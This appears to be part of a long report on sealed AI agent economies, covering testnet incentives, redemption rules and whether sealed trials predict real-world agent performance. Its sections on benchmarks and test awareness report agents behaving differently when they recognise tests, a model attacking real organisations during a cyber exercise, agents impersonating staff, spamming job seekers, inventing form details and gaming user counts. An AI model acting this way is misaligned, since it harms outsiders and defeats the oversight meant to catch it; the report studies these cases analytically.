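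Laban and Larrain describe another explanation, from the economists Bartolini and Drazen, in which a government that removes controls on outflows signals that it will treat investors well. An operator that seals its market may send the opposite signal. Firms could reasonably suspect that an operator cautious enough to block all redemption will be quick to impose other restrictions later.

### Who runs a network whose tokens are worthless

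A blockchain is a ledger that many independently owned computers maintain together. On a main network, the people who run these computers earn tokens that they can sell. A test network is a copy where programmers try out software before risking real money on it. Its tokens work the same way, but the developers intend them to have no value so that testing is free. In this report's terms, a test network is sealed for money but open for information.

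A closed economy still needs someone to supply its computers, and the developers of Ethereum, one of the largest blockchains, found out early that a network with worthless tokens can attract attackers. On their test network Ropsten, as on the main network at the time, anyone could add computing power and earn tokens by "mining", which means competing to add entries to the ledger. In February 2017 a large miner flooded Ropsten with pointless transactions and slowed it severely. A group of Ethereum companies then proposed a replacement, Kovan (2017), and blamed Ropsten's design. They argued that because nobody could make money by mining honestly, the only significant economic reason to bring powerful hardware to a test network was to attack it.

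The usual argument against sealing is that capable participants will stay away. According to the Kovan proposal, some do come, and they are the ones who gain from doing damage, though the proposal also says that nobody knew what this attacker wanted. An operator of a sealed agent economy might have a similar problem if a deployer could profit outside it by sabotaging a rival's tests.

Kovan solved this problem by replacing miners with trusted companies that ran the computers themselves. Most of these companies were building products on Ethereum and needed somewhere reliable to test them, so they got an information return large enough to justify paying for a few servers.

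Goerli, a later test network, relied on much the same people. When the Ethereum Foundation announced that Goerli would close, the teams that write and test Ethereum's software held most of the stake, the tokens that determine a computer's influence over the network. The Foundation's *Goerli Long Term Support Update* (2023) set a closing date that turned out to be 13 April 2024. Nearly all of the computers had left by 18 March. The Foundation said community members had been running them "altruistically". Bitcoin's test network also has no economic incentive to mine, which makes its computing power hard to predict, according to the engineer Jameson Lopp.

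People do supply computing to a network that money can't enter or leave, and the Goerli test network ran for years this way. But they supply only what they need for their own testing or can spare, and they leave when they no longer need the network.

### How Goerli's tokens gained a price

In February 2023, tokens on Goerli, an Ethereum test network, began to sell for real money, although they were supposed to be worthless. *Ethereum Testnets, Goerli ETH, and a Way Forward*, by Colin Adams of ChainSafe, the company that first had the idea for the network, explains how the tokens had become scarce. Goerli had become the place to rehearse a major change to Ethereum, and the number of programmers who wanted its tokens had grown quickly. Programmers got the tokens from "faucets", websites that give away small amounts, but other people drained these with automated programs. The developers could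 not create an unlimited supply without changing the network's underlying rules.

DL News' *LayerZero faces backlash over monetising ‘no value’ Ethereum sandbox tokens* reported that applications had locked up around 80 percent of Goerli ether, a sandbox version of Ethereum's main currency. Programmers searched chat rooms for spare tokens, and some were already buying them in small private deals. LayerZero, a company whose software connects blockchains, then opened a public market where anyone could swap real ether for Goerli ether. Its chief executive, Bryan Pellegrino, said that everyone in the company had felt the shortage.

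The price of Goerli ether started at 10 cents and soon fell. One developer told DL News that he expected it to drop to zero quite quickly. It stood at 7 cents that Friday and passed $1.60 over the weekend, according to CoinDesk's *Start of the End?* (2023). The Defiant's *Traders Speculate on Goerli Even as Ethereum Devs Move On* reported $1.5 million of trading within 24 hours, when Ethereum's developers were already planning to move to another network.

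Very little of this was productive investment. Mudit Gupta, the security chief at the blockchain company Polygon, guessed that perhaps 0.1 percent of buyers wanted the tokens for testing. He opposed the market, so his figure may be too low, but someone also launched a joke currency on Goerli within days, which suggests that many buyers wanted the tokens for something else. Adams objected that a market didn't increase the supply of tokens and only encouraged people to stay on an obsolete network. The price also didn't keep Goerli running, since its computers disappeared about a year later, after the teams behind them decided to leave.

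Jahr (2024), in *Testnet 4*, sets out the rules for a new Bitcoin test network to replace one that had run for 13 years. One reason he quotes for replacing it is that people were buying and selling its coins. In March 2025, Nicon (2025) wrote in *The Future of Bitcoin Testnet*, a post to the Bitcoin developers' mailing list, that people had started trading the new coins too.

Pellegrino argued on the podcast Unchained that a test network open to everyone cannot keep its tokens free. The Ethereum Foundation responded by sending programmers to Sepolia, a test network where only approved parties run the computers and tokens are easy to create in large amounts. Tokens that anyone can get by asking are unlikely to sell for much.

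An agent economy cannot copy that solution. Programmers need only enough tokens to run a test, so it does no harm if everyone has plenty. Agents use credits to decide who gets the computing time or the forecast, which doesn't work if anyone can have credits for free. The credits have to be scarce and buy something people want. Goerli's tokens met both conditions, and people could transfer them, so they acquired a price even though their creators opposed it. An operator might ban transfers between deployers except as payment for work, but two deployers could get around the ban by inventing some work.

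### Why some networks pay their testers

Other blockchain developers decided they could not rely on goodwill. Massa's *Testnet Staking Rewards Program* says that because its test tokens have no value, it will reward people in main-network tokens once the main network exists. It gives each computer a monthly score of up to 120 points: up to 50 for doing its share of the work, 40 for being reachable by other computers, and 30 for being in a different place from the rest.

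More than 350 computers had joined Massa's first test network within a week of its launch in July 2021, before the scored rounds began in August. This suggests that payment was unnecessary, although some of the people running them may have expected a reward from the start. They also risked little. Massa gave full marks for location to people who ran the software at home, so an ordinary computer was presumably enough, whereas the logistics company's agents cost $900 a month each.

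Cosmos, another blockchain project, held a contest on its test network. Cosmos' *Announcing — Incentivized Testnet Game* states that the prizes were meant to increase participation. A later notice, Cosmos' *The Game of Stakes is Open for Registration!!*, promised main-network tokens to the operators whose computers best survived one another's attacks. Chorus One's *The Case for Incentivized Testnets* adds that such prizes let operators earn a stake in the later network through work instead of buying one. Chorus One runs these computers as a business, so it had an interest in the prizes.

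IOG, the company that builds Cardano, had a more specific reason to pay. It wanted to test the reward system itself, and its *Incentivized Testnet* argues that only real rewards can show how people respond to rewards. IOG copied everyone's balance of ada, Cardano's main currency, onto a test network at a chosen moment. People could use the copied ada to help run the network and earn more, but they could not spend it or move it out. When the test ended, IOG would pay their earnings, but not the copied balance, in real ada on the main network. The test economy was therefore closed while it ran, but participants knew they would eventually be able to take their earnings out.

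All three projects ran unpaid tests before they added rewards. Their announcements are good evidence that developers with a lot at stake thought unpaid participation would not be enough. The announcements are weaker evidence of how much difference the rewards made, because none compares turnout with and without them.

Polkadot's developers went further and gave up on worthless tokens. In 2019 they announced Kusama, an early, unaudited version of their blockchain, with a token called KSM that people could buy and sell from the beginning. Anyone who had bought Polkadot's own token in advance received an equal share of KSM. In *Announcing the Kusama Network*, Polkadot's founder, Gavin Wood, says the developers had decided to dispense with "fake networks with pre-designed incentivizations". They also set aside 1 percent of Polkadot's tokens to eventually reward Kusama's community.

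Web3 Foundation's *K for Kusama* explains why the tokens had to be worth something. A blockchain's rules work by making some actions profitable and others costly, so a mistake in the rules may go unnoticed until someone finds a way to profit from it. People have little reason to look for such mistakes if the tokens are worthless. Because Kusama's tokens had value, people had a reason to look, and the developers found and fixed at least one fault in the system of penalties before it could affect Polkadot. The drawback is that people who lose tokens on Kusama lose real money.

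Kusama also attracted developers. By January 2022, 16 separate blockchains were running on it, not counting one maintained by Polkadot's own developers, compared with 5 on Polkadot. The comparison overstates Kusama's appeal, because most teams tried their software there first and its developers had planned for it to have room for more blockchains. But some teams had no plans to move to Polkadot, and the Web3 Foundation wrote that the test network was becoming a network in its own right. In August 2025, Polkadot still described Kusama's platform for applications as a test environment with economic incentives.

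These networks resemble a sealed agent economy more closely than a country with capital controls does. They have an artificial currency and software that acts for outsiders, and in most of them the developers wanted the currency to stay worthless. When it did, the computers were paid for mainly by the network's own developers, companies that needed to test products, and volunteers. Developers who wanted strangers to commit more generally let some money leave the network, either immediately or later. The main reason to be cautious about the comparison is that people in this business are used to getting rich from tokens, and may expect payment for things that a logistics company would do in exchange for information.

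### Betting on the opening

Cardano's testers knew that they would eventually receive their money. Deployers in a sealed agent economy could only guess at the odds.

If redemption came at once, the logistics company would break even at odds of 40 percent, but a delay raises the odds it needs. Suppose it thinks the operator may redeem all credits at face value in two years, and it discounts future money at 20 percent a year. An agent earns 3,000 credits a month at a cost of $1,200. If redemption were certain, those credits would be worth 3,000/1.2², or $2,083, today. At odds of 50 percent they are worth only $1,042, so the company should stay out. To break even, it needs odds of just under 58 percent.

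| Odds of full redemption | Opening in 1 year | In 2 years | In 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | $1,000 | $833 | $694 |
| 50% | $1,250 | $1,042 | $868 |
| 60% | $1,500 | $1,250 | $1,042 |
| 80% | $2,000 | $1,667 | $1,389 |
| 100% | $2,500 | $2,083 | $1,736 |

The company that joins a sealed economy and the one that stays out face the same market. If firms disagree about how likely the seal is to hold, the economy will tend to attract those that think it least likely.

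Other returns make such a bet easier to justify. If the company also learns something worth $200 a month from each agent, credits need to cover only $1,000 of the cost, and a 48 percent chance of redemption is enough. Neither the information nor the chance of redemption would have persuaded the company on its own. An operator that saw the agents arrive could not tell how much each reason had contributed to the decision, and might conclude that the information alone was enough.

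A firm that puts the odds of an opening at 50 percent should not send agents two years before the expected date. Credits earned later are held for less time, and they become worth their cost about 15 months before the opening. Investment might therefore stay low for a long time and then rise sharply on a rumour. Someone looking only at the number of agents could easily mistake that rise for a sign that the market had begun to work.

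Full redemption also requires a lot of money. If a thousand agents each accumulate 3,000 credits a month for two years, their deployers will hold claims on $72 million, which the operator can pay only if it has taken in that much. The blockchain projects avoided this problem by paying in newly created tokens, whose value depended on what other people would pay for them. An operator without such a token would need dollars, and firms that doubt it will have enough should lower their estimate of what a credit will be worth.

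An operator might welcome these bets at first, since they bring in agents that it doesn't have to pay for. But if it sealed the economy to prevent contagion, its market is now full of firms that want the seal removed, and the larger their balances, the harder they will press. If they succeed, many may try to cash in their balances on the same day, which is close to the kind of shock the seal was meant to prevent.

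Announcing that the seal is permanent would not help much if firms expect the operator to change its mind. Leaving them nothing to redeem would be more convincing. Ephemery, one of the test networks that the Ethereum Foundation recommends, resets every week, so nobody can build up a balance there in the hope that it will be worth something one day. Even a weekly reset would not remove all outside value. Peter Todd, a Bitcoin developer whom Nicon quotes, points out that space on a test network is valuable in itself, and that some uses of it, including scams, don't need the records to last.

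Wiping out balances every week would also have a drawback, because deployers could no longer save credits for urgent occasions the way people save karma. A longer interval, perhaps a few months, would allow some saving but also give firms more to lobby for. Whatever the interval, firms that had joined only for the chance of redemption would probably leave after the first reset, and the operator would then learn how many of its agents had been there for other reasons.

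## Whether results from a sealed economy hold outside it

Many of the firms that stayed after such a reset would be there to learn something, and what they learned would be worth paying for only if it also held outside the sealed market. The logistics company mainly wants to know whether its agents will get good prices from real suppliers, not how well they buy forecasts with credits.

*External validity* is the extent to which a result found in one setting holds in another. Internal validity is the extent to which a trial correctly identifies the cause of its own results. A trial in a sealed market can have high internal validity because the operator controls everything in the market, but its results may still not hold in other markets.

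Suppose the company is thinking of releasing an agent into the open market. A good agent will gain $40,000 there over a year, a bad one will lose $40,000, and the company thinks both equally likely, so releasing the agent untested is worth nothing on average. If a sealed trial gives the right verdict with probability *q*, and the company releases the agent only if it passes, the trial is worth

½ × *q* × $40,000 − ½ × (1 − *q*) × $40,000 = $20,000 × (2*q* − 1)

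A trial that is always right is worth $20,000, and one that does no better than a coin toss is worth nothing. Running ten agents for a month at $1,200 each costs $12,000, so a trial of that size pays for itself only if it is right at least 80 percent of the time.

Repeating the trial reduces errors due to chance but not errors due to differences between the sealed market and the open one, so the estimate can become more precise and still be wrong.

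### What a closed market leaves out

In a simulated market, the designer has to decide how buyers respond to prices and advertising, so an agent's profit partly reflects that decision. Agents sent by real firms would be more realistic buyers, but their credits would have no use outside the sealed economy. They might spend them freely for that reason, or hoard them as the agents in the simulated town in Pokhara did. Either way, the prices would be a poor guide to what anyone would pay in dollars.

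Nobody loses real money in a sealed economy. This probably affects the agents less than the people supervising them, because language models seem to work about as well for nothing as for a promised payment. A company that would check every purchase its agent made in dollars might go weeks without checking purchases made in credits.

The boundary also keeps out most fraudsters, because they want money they can spend outside it. An agent may therefore look safe only because it has never dealt with a seller who takes payment and delivers nothing. The operator can simulate fraud, but only the kinds it has thought of.

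The agents in a sealed economy may also differ from those outside it. Deployers may keep their best agents out, because those cost the most to run or because rivals would learn from watching them. Suppose the company's agent saves 8 percent when it bargains with cheap agents but only 2 percent against capable ones. In a sealed market where nine sellers in ten use cheap agents, it saves 7.4 percent on average. If half the sellers outside use capable agents, it will save only 5 percent there. The company could correct for this if it knew which sellers used capable agents and had bargained with enough of them, but if none took part, it would have no data for the correction.

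### Simulated profits and real losses

Andon Labs, a company that tests whether AI agents can run businesses, has put them in charge of simulated and real vending machines. In the simulation, *Vending-Bench 2*, a model gets $500 and a simulated year to run a machine in San Francisco. It looks for suppliers, haggles with them by email, sets prices and pays a fee of $2 a day. Sales depend on factors such as price, weather, season and day of the week. The run ends early if the model fails to pay the fee for more than ten days in a row. Over five runs per model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest average final balance, at $15,515, and OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol averaged $9,619.

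GPT-5.6 Sol did much worse with a real business. In Bottleneck Labs' *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business*, it took over a working iPhone app with 61 users and had 24 hours and $350 to grow it. It finished with 66 users, $250.50 and no new revenue. The missing $99.50 matches the price of a campaign it set up to pay testers to use the app, which would have raised the user count without finding real customers.

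The same model was one of the seven in Bottleneck Labs' later 72-hour trial, in which no agent earned anything from a customer. Together the agents sent 2,797 emails and attracted 11 genuine visitors, none of whom became a user. Almost every agent chose to sleep for most of the trial.

The most recent trial, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* (MMM-Bench), appeared in December 2026. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) explains that three models each started five businesses, and each business had $1,000, a bank account, web hosting and email. The models could not send unsolicited messages, had to deliver within 24 hours, and had to offer something that a customer couldn't get by asking a chatbot. All 15 businesses lost money. Together they made 12 sales worth $826 and lost $2,742, not counting computing costs.

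| Trial and model | Business | Starting money | Length | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vending-Bench 2, GPT-6 Astra | Simulated vending machine | $500 | One simulated year | Average gain of $15,015 |
| Vending-Bench 2, GPT-5.6 Sol | Simulated vending machine | $500 | One simulated year | Average gain of $9,119 |
| Bottleneck Labs, GPT-5.6 Sol | Existing phone app | $350 | 24 hours | $99.50 spent, no new revenue |
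| Bottleneck Labs, seven models | New businesses | $300 each | 72 hours | $360 spent in total, no revenue |
| MMM-Bench, GPT-6.2 Astra | Five new businesses | $1,000 each | 77 hours | Average loss of $89, no sales |
| MMM-Bench, Claude Fable 5.2 | Five new businesses | $1,000 each | 77 hours | Average loss of $203, 11 sales |
| MMM-Bench, Gemini 4 Neon | Five new businesses | $1,000 each | 77 hours | Average loss of $256, 1 sale |

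The simulated and real trials in this table differ in almost every other respect too, so the table doesn't show that simulated profits disappear in the real world. GPT-6 Astra's gain over a simulated year averages only $132 per 77 hours, and its simulated business may well have been losing money after three days, since a vending machine's owner has to buy stock before selling any. A vending machine also has passers-by from the start, whereas the agents in the real trials had to find strangers and persuade them to buy.

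A fairer comparison would keep the task the same, and Project Vend comes close. In mid-2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs put Claude in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop lost money at first, partly because of an ill-judged discount scheme, according to IntuitionLabs. By that August, agents were running seven real machines in company offices, according to Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). They chose the stock, set the prices and could pay people to restock the machines. Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson told Fortune (2026) that after six months the Anthropic machine was doing so well that it had become a bit boring, and that he doubted humans could do much better.

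Petersson was talking about his own company's project, and the shop's customers worked in the same building. Still, agents seem to have learned to run a vending machine profitably both in simulation and in the real world, so the losses elsewhere may come more from the difficulty of finding customers than from the difference between simulated and real money. These comparisons are only suggestive, because the models changed along with the tasks.

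MMM-Bench shows how much a simulation's result can depend on a single assumption. Every sale came through Google ads. Claude turned 1.7 percent of clicks into purchases, while a typical business run by people manages about 4 percent. At 4 percent, Claude would have made about 26 sales instead of 11, bringing in roughly $940 more and offsetting nearly all of its combined loss of $1,013, before the cost of serving the extra customers. A simulation that assumed the usual 4 percent would therefore have shown Claude almost breaking even.

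An OpenAI model came first in both of Andon Labs' tests, but for opposite reasons. The best models on Vending-Bench 2 work steadily all year and find good prices, often by haggling persistently. GPT-6.2 Astra won MMM-Bench by turning customers away, selling nothing and spending only $65 per business on advertising. Its lead over Claude is also weak evidence that it is the better manager. With only five businesses each, the $113 gap between their average losses could easily be due to chance, since Astra's losses ranged from $18 to $254 and Claude's from $95 to $503.

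### Models that recognise a test

Some models notice that they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and may then behave differently. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's figures for Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator examined the model's internal activity during automated safety audits, and a judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10. Of these transcripts, 43 percent scored at least 6, meaning that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this affected a concrete choice. For three earlier models, the figure was 32 to 36 percent. But cheema points out that Anthropic says little about how the model's behaviour changed, or even in which direction. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-6.2 Astra, discussed in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), also found more signs that the model knew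 it was being evaluated.

An incident at the UK AI Security Institute in July 2026 shows how hard such behaviour is to interpret. The institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, but left its internet access on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues then recreated the situation in simulation for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). The model often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that the people it was attacking were simulated too. Models from other companies produced similar results.

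Järviniemi and colleagues found that the model often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Its belief that it was in a simulation may therefore have been more of an excuse than a cause. Newer Claude models attacked less often but more often said that they were being tested. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. The answer matters to deployers because the effects of better training should carry over to an open market, while good behaviour reserved for tests would not.

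Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model has reasoned that everything is simulated. Good behaviour is weaker evidence, since a model that recognises the test may behave better than it otherwise would. A single fraud in a sealed economy is therefore stronger evidence of how its agents would behave outside it than a year without fraud.

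Test awareness is less of a problem for measuring skill. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) told their agent that they were evaluating it, reasoning that completing the task would still show that it could do it. The logistics company could likewise trust a sealed trial in which its agent planned a difficult delivery route. Profit is harder to interpret because it can come from skill or from misconduct. In Vending-Bench 2, the model is told that only its bank balance counts, and a model that thinks its suppliers are software may lie to them to get a lower price. Real suppliers who found out would stop dealing with it, so the profit might not last outside the test.

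### What closed tests do better

Kapoor and colleagues favour more *open-world evaluations*, their term for long, messy tasks, usually in real settings. People assess these mainly by reading a few agents' records closely, instead of computing one score from hundreds of runs. In their first trial, an agent had to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. It built and submitted the app in about 45 minutes, and Apple approved it ten days later. The agent had also invented a phone number for Apple's review form, which a test that recorded only success or failure would not have shown. In MMM-Bench, when sign-up forms asked for a date of birth, Gemini 4 Neon twice made one up, while Claude refused to. A simulation would have included such a form only if its designer had thought to add it.

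An open trial can underestimate an agent's ability but still be a fair test of the profit it would make unaided. In the app business that GPT-5.6 Sol ran, a broken payment service stopped it from using its bank card, and bot detectors kept it off sites where it might have found users. Kapoor and colleagues would let a person deal with obstacles like these, because they want to know the most an agent can do. A deployer that wants to know what the agent will earn unaided should leave the obstacles in place.

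Kapoor and colleagues also concede that open-world evaluations are hard to repeat, can't cleanly rank models, and become less comparable as the world changes. For example, Santa Picked Up, one of Claude's businesses in MMM-Bench, made four of its 11 sales in the first days of December, so a run in March couldn't be expected to produce the same result.

In a closed market, an experimenter can start every agent from the same position and run each one as often as the budget allows. Andon Labs has scored 63 models on Vending-Bench 2. An experimenter can also change one thing at a time. For example, they can test whether dishonest suppliers cause bankruptcies by running the market with and without such suppliers and keeping everything else the same. Anthropic did something similar in Project Swap when it re-ran the book exchange with different models. In an open market, the weather, the competitors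 and the customers would all have changed by the next run.

Closed tests are also the only acceptable way to study some failures. In Bottleneck Labs' trial, an agent running on Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' email addresses and sent them so many advertisements that one of them complained publicly. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports that an agent in charge of a real café in Stockholm impersonated Andon Labs' employees in emails to the alcohol licensing department. After being told to stop, it did so again under another colleague's name. Neither the job seekers nor the licensing officials had agreed to take part in an experiment. A live trial that might set off a market crash would be much worse, so imperfect evidence from a sealed market may be all that anyone can get beforehand.

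Developers can train for a repeatable test. Kapoor and colleagues note that any task precise enough to use as a benchmark is also precise enough to optimise for. The best score on Vending-Bench 2 has risen by about $822 a month, and some of that increase may come from practice on similar tasks rather than better business sense. A sealed market where new firms kept bringing new agents would be harder to train for, but also harder to repeat exactly.

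Closed tests can become more realistic if their designers learn from open ones. After seeing what happened to its real vending machines, Andon Labs added hostile suppliers, late deliveries and customers demanding refunds to its simulation. An operator with no open market to learn from would have to guess what to add.

### What the results are worth to a firm

A sealed trial is a good way to find out whether an agent can do a task at all, which of two auction rules leads to fewer bankruptcies among a given set of agents, or whether a particular kind of fraud is possible. It is much less reliable for predicting how much an agent will earn outside, how often it will cause harm there, or how strangers will respond to it. Even the auction comparison could come out differently once outsiders tried to exploit the rules.

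A trial can be useful even if it predicts profit poorly, because it can still reject some bad agents. In the earlier example, suppose every good agent and 60 percent of bad ones pass, because the faults of those bad agents would show only against frauds that the sealed market lacks. The trial is then worth ½ × $40,000 − ½ × 0.6 × $40,000, or $8,000, which would pay for six agents for a month.

That changes if a bad agent could lose $400,000. Releasing every agent that passed would then lose an average of $100,000 per agent tested, so the company would release none of them, and the trial would be worth nothing to it. The trial would affect the decision only if fewer than one in ten bad agents passed. So a sealed market is least useful for approving agents when a mistake would be most expensive, unless it imitates the dangers outside very well.

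A sealed economy may still be useful for finding faults in its agents, if somebody can fix them. An AI developer can retrain a model that cheats its trading partners. A logistics company that rents its model can only add instructions, supervise it more closely or choose another one. This is another reason to expect developers to gain more from the information than ordinary businesses do.

A firm will also compare the sealed trial with a small open one. Giving an agent $1,000 and three days in the real market is cheap, and the results come from real customers. If the firm would run that trial anyway, the sealed market is worth only what it adds to those results. That may be very little for a purchasing agent with a strict spending limit, but it could be a great deal for a developer that needs to compare fifty versions of a model under identical conditions or study a market panic among a thousand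 agents.

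## Opening the boundary a little, or paying firms to take part

An operator whose sealed market attracts too few agents can let deployers take out a little of what their agents earn, or keep the market sealed and find someone outside it to pay the deployers. Either remedy lowers a deployer's cost of adding an agent, so the earlier example works for both. In that example, an agent costs $1,200 a month and earns 3,000 one-dollar credits. A firm with *n* agents gains knowledge worth $12,000 × √*n* a month from them, and it sends 25 agents if it can't redeem any credits.

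### Fees, caps and waiting periods

Roblox already runs a large restricted exit, though for people and not for AI agents. Users of its online platform build games for one another and earn a currency called Robux. The *Developer Exchange* lets creators exchange earned Robux for ordinary money once they have at least 30,000. *Earned Robux, Earned Robux Balance and DevEx Rates* excludes Robux that a creator bought, received with a subscription or made by trading items, and lets Roblox alone decide which Robux count as earned.

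Roblox creators earned more than $1.5 billion in 2025, according to the company's *Q4 and Full Year 2025 Financial Results Transcript* (2026). The top 1,000 averaged about $1.3 million each, which would be most of the total. Letting people cash out, even with restrictions, can therefore attract a lot of work. But better terms for cashing out may matter less than having more customers. Roblox raised its exchange rate by 8.5 percent in September 2025. Payouts in the last quarter were 70 percent higher than a year earlier, but the number of daily users had also grown by 69 percent.

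The simplest restriction is a *redemption fee*. With a fee of 80 percent, each agent brings out $600 a month, so its net cost to the firm falls from $1,200 to $600. The firm adds agents until what it would learn from the next one is worth less than $600, at 6,000/√*n* = 600, or *n* = 100. Deployment quadruples from 25 agents, and $60,000 leaves the market each month. Since the first 25 agents would have been deployed anyway, $800 leaves for each of the 75 additional agents.

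A *cap* limits how much each firm may redeem. Tomašev and colleagues mention a version for community currencies, which can restrict exchange to a fairly low limit instead of banning it. Suppose the operator redeems credits at full value up to $15,000 per firm per month. Five agents earn that much, and the firm can't redeem anything a sixth earns, so it still sends 25 agents and keeps the extra $15,000. A cap doesn't change how many agents this firm sends unless it exceeds $75,000, and attracting 100 agents would require a cap of $300,000, five times the amount that leaves the economy under the fee.

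But the cap attracts more agents than the fee from an ordinary business that learns a tenth as much. In a sealed market, the business just breaks even on one agent. Under the fee it still sends only one, because a second would teach it $497 worth and bring out $600, for a total of $1,097, which is less than the $1,200 cost. Under the $15,000 cap it sends five. So a cap is better for attracting a few agents from each of many logistics companies, though a fee is better for attracting many from AI developers.

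A cap per firm also gives a firm a reason to pose as several. If the logistics company registered ten subsidiaries, it could redeem everything that fifty agents earned. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev and colleagues propose requiring each agent's identifier to point to the verified legal identity of its owner before the agent can enter the market. That helps only if the operator also finds out who owns the companies that own the agents, because companies are cheap to set up.

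A *waiting period* does little to deter firms. At the same 20 percent discount rate, a two-year wait reduces the value of an agent's monthly earnings to $2,083, or 69 percent of face value. That is still more than the agent costs, even before the firm has learned anything. The wait would have to exceed five years to limit the number of agents, and last nearly nine years to have the same effect as the 80 percent fee.

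| Rule | What an extra agent brings out | Agents from a firm that learns a lot | Money leaving per month | Agents from a firm that learns a tenth as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No redemption | $0 | 25 | $0 | 1 |
| 80 percent fee | $600 | 100 | $60,000 | 1 |
| $15,000 cap per firm | $3,000 for the first five, then $0 | 25 | $15,000 | 5 |
| Two-year wait | $3,000, worth $2,083 now | No limit | $3,000 per agent, two years later | No limit |

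Shorter waits instead give the operator time to detect fraud. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for agents that deal across organisational boundaries, recommends a mandatory delay between an agent's decision and the resulting market action, so that providers, regulators and other agents have longer to respond. A delay before firms cash in their credits works the same way. A 30-day hold costs a firm only about 1.5 percent of the value of its credits, and it gives the operator a month to find out whether those credits came from fraud. Giving each month's credits their own waiting period also prevents deployers from all cashing in on the same day.

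### Computing power and checked work

The operator could redeem credits only for computing power. *ClawCoin* (2026), which proposes a currency anchored to the price of computing, starts from the fact that an agent cannot act without a funded budget for running its model. Deployers already pay that bill in dollars, so $600 of computing is worth about as much to them as $600 in cash, as long as each agent uses at least that much. In the example, the firm would again send 100 agents. It would receive no cash, but the operator would owe a computing supplier $60,000 a month. To prevent resale, the operator would have to deliver the computing directly to registered agents.

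Letting agents redeem their earnings for computing gives a thief less to steal, but it may increase the risk of a sudden, self-reinforcing rise in what a group of agents can do, because the agents that earn the most can buy the most computing. *Distributional AGI Safety* is partly about this risk, and it lists agents monopolising computing resources among the warning signs that should trigger automatic quotas or quarantine. An operator mainly worried about a financial crash might like redemption in computing, while one worried about runaway capability would probably rather pay cash.

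Someone has to check the work that leaves the sealed economy, and the cost of checking reduces the number of agents a firm sends. Suppose credits stay sealed, but each agent produces 40 pieces of work a month that are worth $20 each to its deployer outside. A reviewer paid $60 an hour spends ten minutes on each piece. Checking then costs $400 of the $800 the work is worth, the net cost of an agent falls to $800, and the firm sends 56 agents. Checking their work takes about 370 hours a month, which is more than two full-time jobs. If reviewers check only one piece in ten, the firm sends 186 agents and checking takes 124 hours.

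Checking fewer pieces is attractive, provided somebody can choose the right ones. *AESP* (2026), a design for agents that make payments, puts every action through eight automatic tests, including a limit per transaction, a list of approved addresses and a budget. An action that fails any test goes to a person's device for approval. These tests will catch an unusually large payment to a stranger, but a subtly wrong forecast would probably pass all eight.

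*Virtual Agent Economies* proposes more layers of oversight. AI overseers watch the market and flag anomalies, a second automated layer puts temporary holds on accounts while it gathers evidence, and human experts review only the hardest cases. This keeps the amount people have to read manageable, but the safety of opening the boundary then depends mostly on the AI overseers. If they run on the same models as the agents they watch, they may miss the same things those agents miss.

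### What the comparison leaves out

The comparison assumes that every agent earns 3,000 credits however many others there are. That is generous, since a market with four times as many sellers need not have four times as much to buy. Take the opposite extreme, in which the agents of each firm share a fixed 75,000 credits a month, on average, however many they are. With many firms in the market, each one treats earnings per agent as given, and under the 80 percent fee it stops adding agents when

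6,000/√*n* + 15,000/*n* = 1,200

This gives about 46 agents per firm instead of 100, with $15,000 leaving each month. The true figure presumably lies somewhere between the two.

The comparison also leaves out where the dollars come from. An operator can pay out only what others have paid in. The 80 percent it keeps as a fee is only cancelled credits unless somebody bought those credits with dollars. A thousand firms with 100 agents each would take out $60 million a month. Roblox can pay its creators because nearly 37 million people pay Roblox each month. If the agents' work has no such paying customers, partial opening becomes a subsidy.

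The most serious omission is contagion. The amount of money leaving is a poor measure of the danger, because failures that spread from agent to agent tend to have a threshold. If each failure causes 0.5 more on average, a single failure leads to two in total, including the first. At 0.9 the total is ten, and at 0.99 it is a hundred. At one or more, only the size of the market limits the total. An operator could widen an opening several times without noticing any difference, and then make a crash possible with the next small step.

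*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026) studies such thresholds in populations of agents built on a common model. How an operator divides up the agents affects how far a failure spreads between them, but some risk remains as long as they share an exposure. Even a fully sealed boundary doesn't remove that risk. If agents on both sides run on the same model, the same flaw can affect both sides at the same time, even if no credits cross the boundary.

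### The case for keeping the seal

Some people would not regard low investment as a problem. *Distributional AGI Safety* considers the possibility that general intelligence will first appear in a network of narrower agents that delegate tasks to one another, and that nobody will notice at once. The network stays sparse and the danger comes later if deploying agents remains costly, but the network may grow faster than the safeguards if the cost falls to nearly nothing. A seal is one way to keep the cost up, so low investment may be what the designers of a sealed market wanted.

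But most agents kept out of a sealed market will go to work in the open economy. Low investment in one sealed market therefore delays the danger only if similar restrictions apply to open markets, which no single operator can arrange.

A better version of the case compares the gains from opening with the harm it might do. Suppose a thousand firms face the 80 percent fee. Each month, the value of each firm's learning rises by $60,000, its agents cost $90,000 more, and outside buyers receive work worth at least the $60,000 they pay for it. The net gain is about $30,000 per firm per month, or $360 million a year in total. If the worst failure that could escape would cost $1 billion, opening is worthwhile unless it raises the annual chance of that failure by more than 36 percentage points. If the cost would be $1 trillion, an added annual chance of one in 2,800 would cancel the gain.

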